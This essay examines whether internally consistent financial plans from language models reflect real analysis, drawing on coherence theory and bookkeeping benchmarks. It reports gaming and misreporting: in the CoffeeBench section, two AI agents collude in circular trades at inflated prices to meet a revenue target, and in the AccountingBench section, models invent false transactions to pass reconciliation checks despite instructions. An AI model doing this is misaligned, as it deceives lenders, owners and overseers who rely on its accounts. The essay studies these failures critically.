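# Do consistent numerical plans from language models reflect real analysis?

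## What is the difference between figures that agree and figures that are right?

A financial plan is a table of linked figures that forecast income and spending. A shop owner writes one to see whether a second branch would pay for itself, and a bank usually wants one before it lends. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write these plans too. Given a paragraph about a business, a model produces several years of revenue, costs and profit, with a reason beside most of the lines. Some of these plans reflect real analysis, but figures can agree with one another and still be wrong about the business. A reader who has only the table cannot easily tell the difference, because the totals tend to add up and the reasons read well.

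### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats the model as a fixed mapping from all the text so far to a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software draws a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A figure such as $1,200,000 is produced the same way as the words around it, a few digits at a time. The network may have learned something that works like addition, and current models get most short sums right, but no step in the procedure guarantees that a total equals the sum of its parts.

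Many models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents this as a context C that leads to a reasoning trace R, made up of sentences R₁ to Rₙ, and then to a final answer A, with special markers separating R from A. Writing out the working can help because the model predicts A from text that includes R, along with any subtotals in it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for a separate property, which is whether R reflects what actually determined A.

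A model can also write a short program or a spreadsheet formula and have ordinary software run it. The software returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The multiplication is then exact, although the model still chose what to multiply. An agent is a language model that uses tools like these over many steps.

### A coffee subscription

Suppose someone asks for a three-year plan for a company that sells coffee by subscription. Each customer pays $300 on 1 January for a year of coffee, which costs the company $120 to supply. The model returns this:

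| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Price | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Revenue | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Supply cost | $240,000 | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| Gross profit | $360,000 | $720,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Marketing | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Other costs | $220,000 | $420,000 | $740,000 |
| Profit | $60,000 | $220,000 | $540,000 |

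Revenue is what the company earns from its customers before any costs. Gross profit is what remains after subtracting the direct cost of the coffee, and profit is what remains after all further costs except tax. The "other costs" line covers wages, rent and similar expenses. The marketing line assumes that the company spends $40 to gain each new customer and that nobody leaves, so 2,000 people join in each of the first two years and 4,000 in year 3.

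Three relations in the table are true by definition. Accountants and modellers call such a relation an identity:

- revenue = customers × price
- gross profit = revenue − supply cost
- profit = gross profit − marketing − other costs

An assumption is a figure that the plan takes as given, such as the $300 price. A derived figure is calculated from assumptions or other figures. A plan is internally consistent when its figures satisfy every relation that must hold among them. This plan is internally consistent, as anyone with a calculator can confirm in a couple of minutes.

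Larger plans need a few more terms, mostly because profit and cash are different. On 1 January of year 1, the coffee company has $600,000 in the bank but has earned none of it, because it owes 2,000 people a year of coffee. By the end of January, it has sent out a twelfth of the coffee, so it has earned $50,000 and still owes $550,000 worth. The income statement records revenue as the company earns it, and the cash flow statement records money as it moves. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one date, and assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity. A forecast that links all three statements is called a three-statement model.

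Analysts often value a company with a discounted cash flow (DCF) calculation, which converts forecast cash flows into today's money. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. The rate is commonly the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which is the average return that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much of the funding each provides. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing, such as a company's cash book and its bank statement, and either showing that they agree or explaining why they do not.

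### How much of the plan a consistency check can reach

The coffee plan has eight figures a year for three years, or 24 in all. Three identities a year give nine relations, which leaves 15 figures free. A planner can choose any number of customers, price, supply cost, marketing and other costs for each year, and revenue, gross profit and profit follow. A planner can also start with the profit they want to show and set other costs to whatever makes the sum work, in which case other costs are a plug. Either way, 15 figures are free, and a consistency check doesn't test how well they were chosen.

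The constant price, the supply cost of $120 per customer and the marketing cost of $40 per new customer make the table look more constrained than this, but they are also assumptions, which no definition requires. Adding detail doesn't reduce the number of free figures either. A line for supply cost per customer adds one figure and one identity (supply cost = customers × supply cost per customer), so five figures a year remain free, as before. A spreadsheet with 200 lines, 150 of them formulas, has 150 relations that the software satisfies automatically and 50 inputs that somebody or something had to choose. The sheet's length is not evidence that anyone tested those inputs.

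A consistency check is useful for the errors it does catch. If revenue in year 2 read $1,250,000, then the figure for customers, price or revenue would have to be wrong, and a reader could tell without knowing anything about coffee. When a person or a model has written out every figure separately, nine relations that hold are also some evidence of careful arithmetic, because there were nine chances to make a mistake. They are not evidence of this if formulas produced the totals.

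### Two versions of year 2

The coffee plan's two most important assumptions, that every customer renews and that a new customer costs $40 to win, have no line in the table. Suppose instead that 30% of customers fail to renew each January and that a new one costs $120. The company would keep 1,400 of its first 2,000 customers and need 2,600 more to reach its target of 4,000 in year 2.

| Year 2 | As written | 30% leave, $120 per new customer |
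|---|---|---|
| Customers kept from year 1 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| New customers | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Revenue | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Gross profit | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Marketing | $80,000 | $312,000 |
| Other costs | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Profit | $220,000 | −$12,000 |

The figures in both columns add up and satisfy the same identities, but the $220,000 profit in the left column is a $12,000 loss in the right.

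Neither change would do this alone. With 30% leaving and the cost still at $40, marketing rises to $104,000 and profit is $196,000. With nobody leaving and the cost at $120, marketing is $240,000 and profit is $60,000. Together, the changes reduce profit by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the 600 replacements also cost $120 each. If both changes applied from the start, the company would lose $100,000 in year 1 and make $76,000 in year 3, and the three-year total would fall from a planned profit of $820,000 to a loss of $36,000.

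Rechecking the sums would not give a reason to prefer one column over the other. Somebody would have to find out how many subscribers to similar services renew and what the company's advertising has cost per customer so far.

### Five properties that a good-looking plan may or may not have

It helps to have separate words for the things that a reader tends to run together when a plan looks good.

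A plan is *fluent* if it reads like the work of someone who knows the trade. "Word of mouth keeps acquisition costs low in the second year" is a fluent sentence, and a language model can attach it to any marketing figure.

*Internal consistency* is the property from the last few paragraphs: the figures satisfy every relation that must hold among them.

A plan is *correctly derived* if its derived figures follow from its assumptions by the right method. A plan can be consistent without being correctly derived. Suppose the coffee company's financial year ended on 30 June. Half of each January payment would then belong to the following year, because the company would not yet have sent that half of the coffee. A plan that counted all $600,000 as revenue on the day it arrived would still satisfy the three identities, but its method and its profit figure would be wrong.

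A figure is *grounded* if a source outside the plan supports it. A roaster's written quotation grounds the $120 supply cost. Without the quotation, the $120 may still be correct, but the reader has no reason to think so except that it appears in the plan.

A plan is *well judged* if its assumptions are sensible for this business, given what anyone could know at the time. A plan can be grounded without being well judged. For example, a real survey might give $40 as the average cost of winning a subscriber to a video service, but that figure is a poor guide to selling coffee by post. No document can confirm the 8,000 customers predicted for year 3, so someone has to weigh past growth, the size of the market and the money available, and then defend a number.

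A plan can be based on real evidence without being consistent or fluent. Suppose an owner's handwritten sheet has an addition error in year 3, but the renewal rate comes from her records and the advertising cost from her invoices. The sheet is inconsistent and probably not fluent, but a lender would still learn more from it than from the table above.

Auditors already assess some of these properties separately. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India's standard on examining forecasts, SAE 3400, requires evidence that management's best-estimate assumptions are "not unreasonable" and, separately, that the forecast is "properly prepared on the basis of the assumptions". The Malta Institute of Accountants' *ISA 540 Revised auditing accounting estimates and disclosures* (2020), a guide to the international standard on estimates in company accounts, covers mathematical correctness with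 the choice of method, and the appropriateness and consistency of the assumptions under a separate heading.

Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) lets a practitioner give stronger assurance about how a forecast was derived than about its assumptions. On how a company prepared the forecast from its stated basis, the practitioner may give either limited assurance or reasonable assurance, which is stronger and is the level of an ordinary audit. On the assumptions and the forecast as a whole, the practitioner may give only limited assurance, even after checking the forecast line by line. A casual reader impressed by the totals in an AI-written plan can easily end up more confident than the practitioner would be about both the derivation and the assumptions.

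### Two senses of "real analysis"

The question whether a plan reflects real analysis can mean two things, and people who argue about it often answer different ones.

The question can be about how the model produced the figures. The model may have worked through the facts of this business, so that the $40 reflects something about coffee drinkers and advertising, or it may have written $40 just because that kind of number tends to follow the words "cost per new customer". Answering this would require knowing what happened in the model between the request and the table.

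The question can also be whether the figures hold up when checked. A reader can recompute the totals with ordinary software, look for a source for each assumption, and see whether marketing spending rises when customers start to leave. These checks don't require a theory of what happens inside a language model.

A plan's figures can withstand checking even if the person presenting them did no analysis, for example because they copied the plan from a competent analyst. Real analysis can also produce wrong figures, as when an analyst does everything properly but starts from a faulty customer list.

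The literature disagrees about what would count as reasoning in the production of a model's output. Højer argues that the usual definitions of reasoning do not match how language models train, process information and generate tokens. On this account, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities and carries no guarantee of logical consistency. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that a lack of causal understanding may no longer explain much if models become about as reliable as reasoners who have it. But the paper also finds it implausible, for many cases of successful reasoning, that the written steps put an identical inner process into words. The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, because a defender of machine reasoning need not believe that the written steps record the model's inner process.

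A lender reviewing a single plan mainly needs to know whether its figures withstand checking. How the model produced them matters for the next plan and for the lines that nobody has time to check. A procedure that reproduces common patterns will probably do well on typical businesses and fail without warning on unusual ones, which a procedure that responds to the facts of each business should be able to handle.

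### Why witnesses who agree are different from figures that agree

People have good reason to be impressed by agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a 1946 explanation by the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, and the story may have been unlikely to begin with. But a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so several of them would be extremely unlikely to tell the same false one by chance. Lewis compared this to drawing marbles from a huge lot that holds a single white one, and getting the white one every time.

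Suppose the true cost of acquiring a new coffee customer is one of ten equally likely values: $20, $40 and so on up to $200. Two sources independently name a value. Each is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong values at random. Both say $40. The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong value is 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.01. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01), or 98%, compared with 70% for either source alone.

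If the second source merely copied the first, the two would agree whether or not the value was right, so the probability would stay at 70%. If it copied half the time, agreement would raise the probability to about 79%. This fits Olsson's (2002) point in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that partial dependence between reports weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it. In the extreme case, the reporters collude, and Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". A novelist working alone does much the same, and Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality.

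Two reports E₁ and E₂ of a claim A are independent if P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and likewise when A is false. This means that once we know whether A is true, the first report should not change how likely we think the second is. For agreement to add support, each source must also be informative on its own. Olsson calls a report E partially reliable when 1 > P(A | E) > P(A), so that it raises the probability of A without making it certain. A perfectly reliable report already makes A certain, so agreement has nothing to add. Agreement between uninformative sources also adds no support. If each source in the example picks among the ten values at random, the value they agree on still has a 10% chance of being right.

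Laurence BonJour, who in 1985 defended the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, disagreed with that last point. He held that independent witnesses need no credibility of their own if enough of what they say agrees. Michael Huemer, in 1997, and then Olsson, more generally, proved that this is false under the definitions above, where P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche has replied that BonJour meant "without credibility" in a weaker sense, in which a source's report leaves its claim at even odds. But a source like that can be quite informative. With ten candidate values, a source that is right half the time does far better than chance, and two such sources that agree are right 90% of the time. Roche's reply may therefore rescue what BonJour meant, but agreement among reports that carry no information still doesn't make their claim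 more probable.

*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes a second way for sources to lose independence, the one that applies to a financial plan. In its example, three sources report on a murder. One says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. Although the sources didn't confer, the coherence of their reports adds no support to the story, because all three rest on the same observation.

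A figure calculated from another figure cannot support it. Revenue of $1,200,000 fits 4,000 customers at $300 each because a person or program multiplied the two, so the fit is not evidence that there are 4,000 customers. Gross profit is not evidence either, because it is calculated from the same 4,000 in more steps. A count of payments from the company's card processor could support the number, because that count comes from the customers themselves and would have been different if there had been fewer of them.

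Bovens and Hartmann also give a formula for how far agreement among independent, equally reliable sources should raise confidence:

P* = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here P* is the probability, after all n reports are in, that every one of them is true, and aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false. The ratio x is the probability that a source reports a claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it reports the claim if the claim is true. In the example of the ten values, both sources make the same claim, so either both claims are true (a₀ = 0.1) or both are false (a₂ = 0.9), and a₁ is zero. A source names $40 with probability 0.7 when that is the true value and with probability 1/30 when it is not, so x is 1/21. The formula again gives 98%. Agreement builds confidence so quickly because each additional independent report multiplies in another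 factor of x, but a derived figure adds no such factor.

Philosophers of BonJour's school, called coherentists, have long faced the problem of the two columns as the alternative systems objection, which says that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. A related complaint, the isolation objection, is that beliefs can cohere with one another without being connected to anything outside them. Most coherentists answer by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. In a plan, the grounded figures have that role.

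Even when witnesses are honest and independent, more coherent testimony may not deserve more belief. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann name three things that affect whether we should believe what several sources tell us: the reliability of the sources, the fit with what we already believe, and the internal coherence of the information. They ask whether more coherence always justifies more belief when the other two stay equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and Olsson proved by different routes that no measure of coherence behaves like that, even with independent and individually credible sources. Several philosophers reject one or other of the premises, often the choice of what to hold equal, and the debate continues. According to the same entry, incoherence is still often a good reason to reconsider. A consistency check on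 a plan should be used in the same way, because a failure deserves attention, while a pass among derived figures is close to what one should expect anyway.

### Other models as witnesses

One way to check the $40 figure is to describe the same business to the same model thirty times, or to three different models, and see whether the answer is always $40. How strongly that agreement supports the figure depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured.

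Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can simply look up. They measured the errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers to the question share, and a remainder that varies from answer to answer. Averaging N answers divides the variance of the remainder by N but does not change the shared error.

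Error shared by a model's answers to the same question accounted for a median 90.6% of the variance. Thirty answers from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, by the standard formula for correlated draws, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) with ρ = 0.906. Pooling thirty answers reduced the error by a median 1.7%. If the answers had shared no error on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

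A model's repeated answers to a question are uncorrelated once we subtract its average error on that question, so in that sense they are independent. But Lewis and Olsson need the answers to be independent given the true value, and they aren't, because if a model's first answer is a hundred times too high, its second probably will be too. Asking the model thirty times therefore shows what it tends to answer, which may be far from the truth.

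Agreement between different models was only slightly better evidence that an estimate was right than one model's agreement with itself. All 15 models skewed their estimates towards about a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. After this shared tendency was removed, different models' errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The study does not identify the cause. Similar training text or features of the questions would produce this pattern, while errors in the answer key explain only a little of it.

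These were small models by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and they ran with extended reasoning switched off. Larger commercial models show the same thing on a different task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face such events too, and the paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between their errors.

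Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a question wrong, more accurate pairs were more likely to give the same wrong answer. These pairs make fewer errors, so their agreement may still be better evidence overall. But when both models are wrong, a reader who compares their answers is less likely to see a disagreement.

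Fortuna and Bertalanič had the models in each team answer alone first, then revise their estimates over two rounds in which they saw one another's. The spread within teams fell by 93%, but the shared error changed by a median of less than 1%. Models that revised without seeing other estimates improved at least as much as those that saw them.

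## How can a model make figures reconcile without checking them?

A language model can make the figures in a plan agree in several ways without anyone examining the business. It can calculate forward from its assumptions, or choose the result first and work backwards to inputs that produce it. It can add a plug, a balancing figure that absorbs any leftover difference. It can also write formulas or code that keep the totals consistent whatever the inputs are.

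### Calculating forward from assumptions

A model that calculates year 3 of the coffee plan forward starts with the assumptions, including 8,000 customers and other costs of $740,000, and derives a profit of $540,000 from them. If a planner doubts the 8,000 and enters 6,000 instead, the profit falls to $260,000.

Most readers probably assume that a table like this one was made this way. Even if it was, one wrong customer number would make five other figures in the column wrong, and the figures would still be consistent with each other.

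### Solving backwards from a target

Suppose the owner has mentioned that investors want to see more than half a million dollars of profit by year 3, and the model has already written "profit reaches $540,000" in the summary at the top. It has also settled every other figure in the column except other costs. The identity for profit then leaves only one possible value:

other costs = gross profit − marketing − profit = $1,440,000 − $160,000 − $540,000 = $740,000

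Nobody has estimated the wages or the rent. The $740,000 is just the remainder, although the model can easily give a reason for it, such as a larger team and a second warehouse.

Other costs need not be the line that gives way. Suppose the owner adds up her salaries and lease and finds that other costs will be $810,000. Calculating forward, year-3 profit is now $470,000. A planner who still wants $540,000 can get it by changing any one of these assumptions:

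| Assumption for year 3 | As written | Value that restores $540,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Price | $300 | $308.75 |
| Marketing cost per new customer | $40 | $22.50 |

The first two changes are small enough that few readers would object to either. An extra 500 customers is an increase of about 6%, and the owner has no year 3 records to contradict it.

Solving backwards is legitimate when the planner presents the answer as a threshold. For example, with other costs at $740,000, the company breaks even in year 3 at about 4,143 customers. The owner can compare that number with what she knows about demand and decide whether the business is safe. Spreadsheet programs have a command for this, called Goal Seek in Excel. The problem arises when someone puts the threshold into the table as a forecast, because the number of customers the company needs then looks like the number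 it expects to have.

Recent models have gone further than adjusting a line in a table. *CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which language models run firms, including coffee roasters. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a roaster whose board judged it on revenue alone, with a target of $20,000. On the first day, it proposed to a rival roaster that each buy the other's starting stock of 30 kg at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price, with payment due in 90 days. When a second GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the trades went ahead, and each firm recorded $30,000 of revenue while ending up with as much coffee as before. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival with the same target, it declined.

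Two GPT-6 Astra agents also traded in a circle when their target was net income, under accounting rules that did not revalue inventory at the end of the period. Each firm counted its sale as income immediately, but counted the coffee it bought as an expense only when it resold it. Each lot stayed on the books at $30,000, though its market value was about $500.

The first agent's message stated its target, which explains how the revenue came about. Someone who read only the accounts would see 30 kg delivered at $1,000 per kg and revenue of $30,000, which is correct multiplication. In this experiment, a current model worked backward from a required figure to the transactions that would produce it. The two models tested behaved differently, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do something similar when asked to write a plan.

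### Absorbing a difference in a plug

A planner can also need a plug without a profit target, whenever two figures that should agree do not. Suppose the coffee plan already puts other costs at $740,000, and the owner asks for a breakdown. The model lists wages of $430,000, rent of $145,000, and software and insurance of $90,000. These total $665,000, which is $75,000 short, so the model adds a $75,000 line for contingency.

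The breakdown now sums to the total. A contingency of about 10% looks prudent and may make a reader trust the plan more. If the gap had been $20,000, the model could have labelled it "professional fees", and a reader would probably not have questioned that either. A language model can easily produce such a line because the total is already in the text it uses to predict the parts.

A line is a plug if its amount was chosen to close the gap, whatever the line is called. If the owner's costs have exceeded her budgets by about 10% in past years, then $75,000 is an estimate based on experience.

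Some balancing figures also correspond to something real. In a three-statement model, analysts often set borrowing equal to any cash shortage. If the coffee company's planned payments exceed its cash by $40,000, it would have to find that money, and the owner can ask whether a bank would lend it. This balancing figure draws attention to a problem, whereas a contingency line that includes an unexplained $75,000 makes a problem harder to notice.

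### Letting formulas enforce the identities

When a model writes a spreadsheet, the profit cell normally contains a formula that subtracts marketing and other costs from gross profit. The software evaluates the formula, so the figures reconcile whether or not the model could have done the subtraction itself.

Every relation in the column also holds for absurd inputs. If someone types 80,000 customers in year 3 instead of 8,000, revenue becomes $24,000,000, marketing becomes $3,040,000, and profit becomes $10,620,000, assuming other costs stay at $740,000. A reader would notice the extra zero, but would be much less likely to notice 8,800 in place of 8,000.

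Professional accountants have good reasons to want formulas. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, a post from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists relations that must hold exactly, such as totals equalling the sum of their parts and the cash flow statement tying to the cash on the balance sheet. It questions the use of language models for calculator work. A model that reviews 10,000 records with 99.9% accuracy still gets ten wrong, and those ten may be important. Formulas are a sound choice for the arithmetic, but the inputs may still be wrong, or the formulas badly chosen.

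A badly chosen formula can act as a plug. Suppose the coffee company begins year 1 with $100,000 of owners' equity, earns its planned $60,000 and pays nothing out, so its equity at the end of the year should be $160,000. But the balance sheet shows assets of $700,000 and liabilities of $550,000, a difference of only $150,000. If the spreadsheet calculates equity by adding the profit to the opening figure, the balance sheet will be out by $10,000 and someone will look for the mistake. If it defines equity as assets minus liabilities instead, it will give $150,000 and the sheet will balance despite the mistake. The check that assets equal liabilities plus equity can then never fail, because the formula for equity is the same equation rearranged.

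### Why a reader cannot tell from the table

Profit equals gross profit minus marketing and other costs, so any three of these four figures determine the fourth. The equation holds whichever figure the planner worked out last. The owner who estimates other costs at $740,000 and calculates the profit will write the same column as the model that chose the profit and calculated the other costs.

Perfect agreement can slightly favour formulas over figures the model worked out itself. Suppose a model that writes out every figure itself gets all nine relations in the coffee plan right 90% of the time, while formulas get them right every time. A reader who initially thinks the two methods equally likely and then finds that all nine relations hold should put the chance that the model worked out each figure itself at 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

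The pattern across years sometimes hints that a planner worked backward to a figure. Other costs in the coffee plan are $110 per customer in year 1, $105 in year 2 and $92.50 in year 3. The sharper fall in year 3 could mean that the planner did this, or that rent and management salaries grow more slowly than sales, as they do in many businesses. An odd price such as $308.75 is a better hint, but a planner who notices it can round the price and adjust another line to make up the difference.

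Unlike the printed table, the spreadsheet file shows which cells hold formulas and which hold typed numbers, but it doesn't show where the typed numbers came from. A reader can ask the model, but the answer is more generated text and may not accurately describe what the model did.

### Balance sheets that do not follow from their own entries

Researchers can learn more than a plan's reader can if they have the correct answer and make the model submit its intermediate records. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues did this with bookkeeping in *FinBalance* (2026). They gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts, tax certificates and other documents from invented businesses, along with the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. From each bundle, the model had to produce journal entries and a final balance sheet.

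A journal entry records one transaction as equal amounts on two sides. When the coffee company receives a $5,000 bill for beans, its stock of beans and the amount it owes both rise by $5,000. Each entry had to cite the documents that supported it.

The main test had 710 bundles of documents, covering eight industries and five levels of difficulty. In 480 bundles, the documents agreed and a correct balance sheet existed. The researchers planted a contradiction in each of the other 230, using 23 kinds of contradiction ten times each. For these bundles, the right response was to report the contradiction, name its kind, and leave the entries and the balance sheet empty. Accountants and finance professionals wrote or reviewed the material at several stages. A certified accountant examined a smaller set of 143 bundles and rejected none of them.

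For each answer to the 480 standard bundles, the researchers scored both the balance sheet the model reported and a replay, which ordinary software produced by applying the model's own entries to the opening balances. Each counted as correct only if every section matched the right answer to the cent.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, relative to the number expected |
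|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

In at least 40% of the standard bundles, DeepSeek Chat submitted entries that led to the right balance sheet but reported a different one, so it had not correctly added up its own entries. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B also submitted the right entries more often than they reported the right balance sheet, by 26 to 31 percentage points. With these four models, a reader would often be wrong to make the natural assumption that a balance sheet is the sum of the sensible entries listed above it.

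GPT-5 has no such gap, and Tumpati and colleagues call it comparatively self-consistent, but its balance sheets were still wrong more than half the time. These errors may be harder for a user to find, because adding up the entries again would often reproduce the wrong balance sheet.

Grok-4.3 comes close to agreement for a worse reason. It submitted only 40% as many entries as the task required. Leaving out a whole entry doesn't unbalance the books, because the debit and the credit are both missing. If the coffee company's bookkeeper loses the $5,000 bill for beans, the stock and the debt are both $5,000 too low, and assets still equal liabilities plus equity.

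Using software to do the addition would have raised most of these scores, but only to the levels in the replay column. Even the best replayed result, for Gemini 3 Flash, left 45% of the balance sheets wrong because the entries themselves had missing transactions, invented ones, or the wrong amount or account. Accuracy also fell with difficulty, with Gemini's reported balance sheets correct for 95% of the easiest bundles but only 2% of the hardest, which combined several complications such as leases, foreign currency and deferred tax.

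Entries with the right numbers often lacked the right support. On the smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of Gemini's entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. When citations were ignored, 57% of its entries were correct, but only 5% of its answers were right when citations also had to match. A list that omitted one of two required documents counted as wrong, so some of the 52% were near misses.

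A stronger instruction to cite carefully reduced the rate by only 1.4 points, while removing every document that wasn't evidence reduced it by 26.4 points. This suggests that the model had trouble choosing among similar documents more than it ignored the instruction. A citation beside a correct figure was therefore poor evidence that the figure came from that document.

The results have clear limits. The documents were synthetic, with clean text and no missing pages, unlike many real office records. The main scores come from a single run of each model. The six models were less capable than the best models of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting while the others had reasoning switched off. A current agent would probably calculate the balance sheet with code and avoid most of the gap between the two columns. It is harder to say how much newer models would improve the entries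 and citations.

### What happened when models learned that their totals disagreed

On the smaller set, Tumpati and colleagues also used the software that replayed the entries to give models feedback. After a model answered, the software compared each section of the reported balance sheet with the replayed one and returned the differences. For example, the feedback might show submitted current assets of $48,500 against the $51,300 implied by the model's entries, a difference of −$2,800. It included no correct values and no hint about which entry to check. The model then had one chance to revise its answer.

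The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models tested. In 45 bundles where Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback repaired 84% of the balance sheets. Drawing three answers and letting software pick the most consistent one repaired only 29%. Telling a model about its inconsistent totals is useful when the documents agree with one another.

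The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictions. The share of contradictory bundles for which they named the right kind of conflict fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller set held only 23 contradictory bundles, so these falls correspond to about three, four and twelve bundles. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is hard to dismiss, but the other two are weak evidence by themselves. Gemini's fall was not statistically significant until a second round of feedback increased it to about 22 points, or five bundles.

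Tumpati and colleagues explain that a model which had missed the contradiction needed a reason to look at the documents again, but instead received a list of differences between totals. The list pushed it towards reconciling them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because a contradiction missed in the first answer would have counted as a miss even without feedback. For the score to fall, the models must also have failed on bundles they would otherwise have got right. They may have withdrawn correct reports when they revised, or the changed set-up may have made them less likely to report a conflict in the first place.

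One of the contradictory bundles shows why a balance check can't catch this kind of problem. A business had charged a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate had expired, and another document gave the California rate as 8.25%. Suppose the invoice was for $10,000. If the model accepts the exemption, the customer owes $10,000, all of which the business has earned. If it applies the tax, the customer owes $10,825, and the business has earned $10,000 and owes the state $825. The books balance either way, so a model under pressure to produce a balance sheet can pick one treatment, and the result won't show that the documents conflicted.

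The coffee company could have the same problem with its own records. Suppose the plan for year 2 shows 4,000 paying customers, but the card processor's report shows 3,700 payments. At $300 each, the two records differ by $90,000. A model instructed only to make the totals agree can add a $90,000 line called "payments in transit". That line is correct if the missing January payments are just late, in which case they will appear in the February report. But if 300 customers have cancelled, the line wrongly shows $90,000 as owed to the company.

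Before anyone added the line, the $90,000 difference was the most useful figure in the file because it suggested, based on a source outside the plan, that something about the customer numbers needed investigation. A procedure that rewards only agreement rewards a model for removing the difference without explaining it.

Without feedback, the six models reported a contradiction in 80% of 1,380 attempts and named the right kind in 72%. Their success depended heavily on the type of contradiction. They correctly identified a bank statement whose closing balance didn't match its transactions 98% of the time, but an unsupported claim to recover tax only 23% of the time. They identified an invoice whose parts didn't add up to its total only 60% of the time, even though spotting that error requires no knowledge of tax.

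### A year of monthly closes

An earlier experiment with real records found that models forced the books to agree. In 2025, Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test based on one year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the company's books month after month, which means recording the month's transactions, checking the balances against other records, and finalizing the figures before the next month begins. Penrose compared the results with a certified public accountant's work.

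Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the main results from Penrose's report. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Errors then accumulated, and later in the year the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, then struggled to correct the mistakes.

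Errors build up in monthly bookkeeping because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose a model misses $2,000 of spending in January and invents a $2,000 payment so that the cash figure matches the bank's. If the missing invoice turns up in February and the model records it properly, the cash figure will be $2,000 too low, and the model will have to find the false payment or invent something else.

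The models in AccountingBench passed the reconciliation checks even as their balances drifted away from the accountant's. Penrose's report, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, described ways to defeat the check, including "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". According to the same quotations, the instructions explicitly prohibited this, but the models lost track of the prohibition while trying to make progress. They could write their own tools in Python, so a lack of exact arithmetic doesn't explain why they forced the match.

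In a discussion of the report on frontpage, one commenter wrote that human bookkeepers very commonly create transactions to reconcile the books, and another replied that accountants call these plug entries. But a colleague can follow up on an entry labelled as a plug, whereas an invented payment to a real supplier looks like any other payment.

AccountingBench found that a model can pass a reconciliation check every month while its books become less accurate. A newer model could do the same if the check only compares totals. The benchmark's other results are now mainly of historical interest, because it covered one company and tested models that are more than a year old.

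### Later tests of bookkeeping

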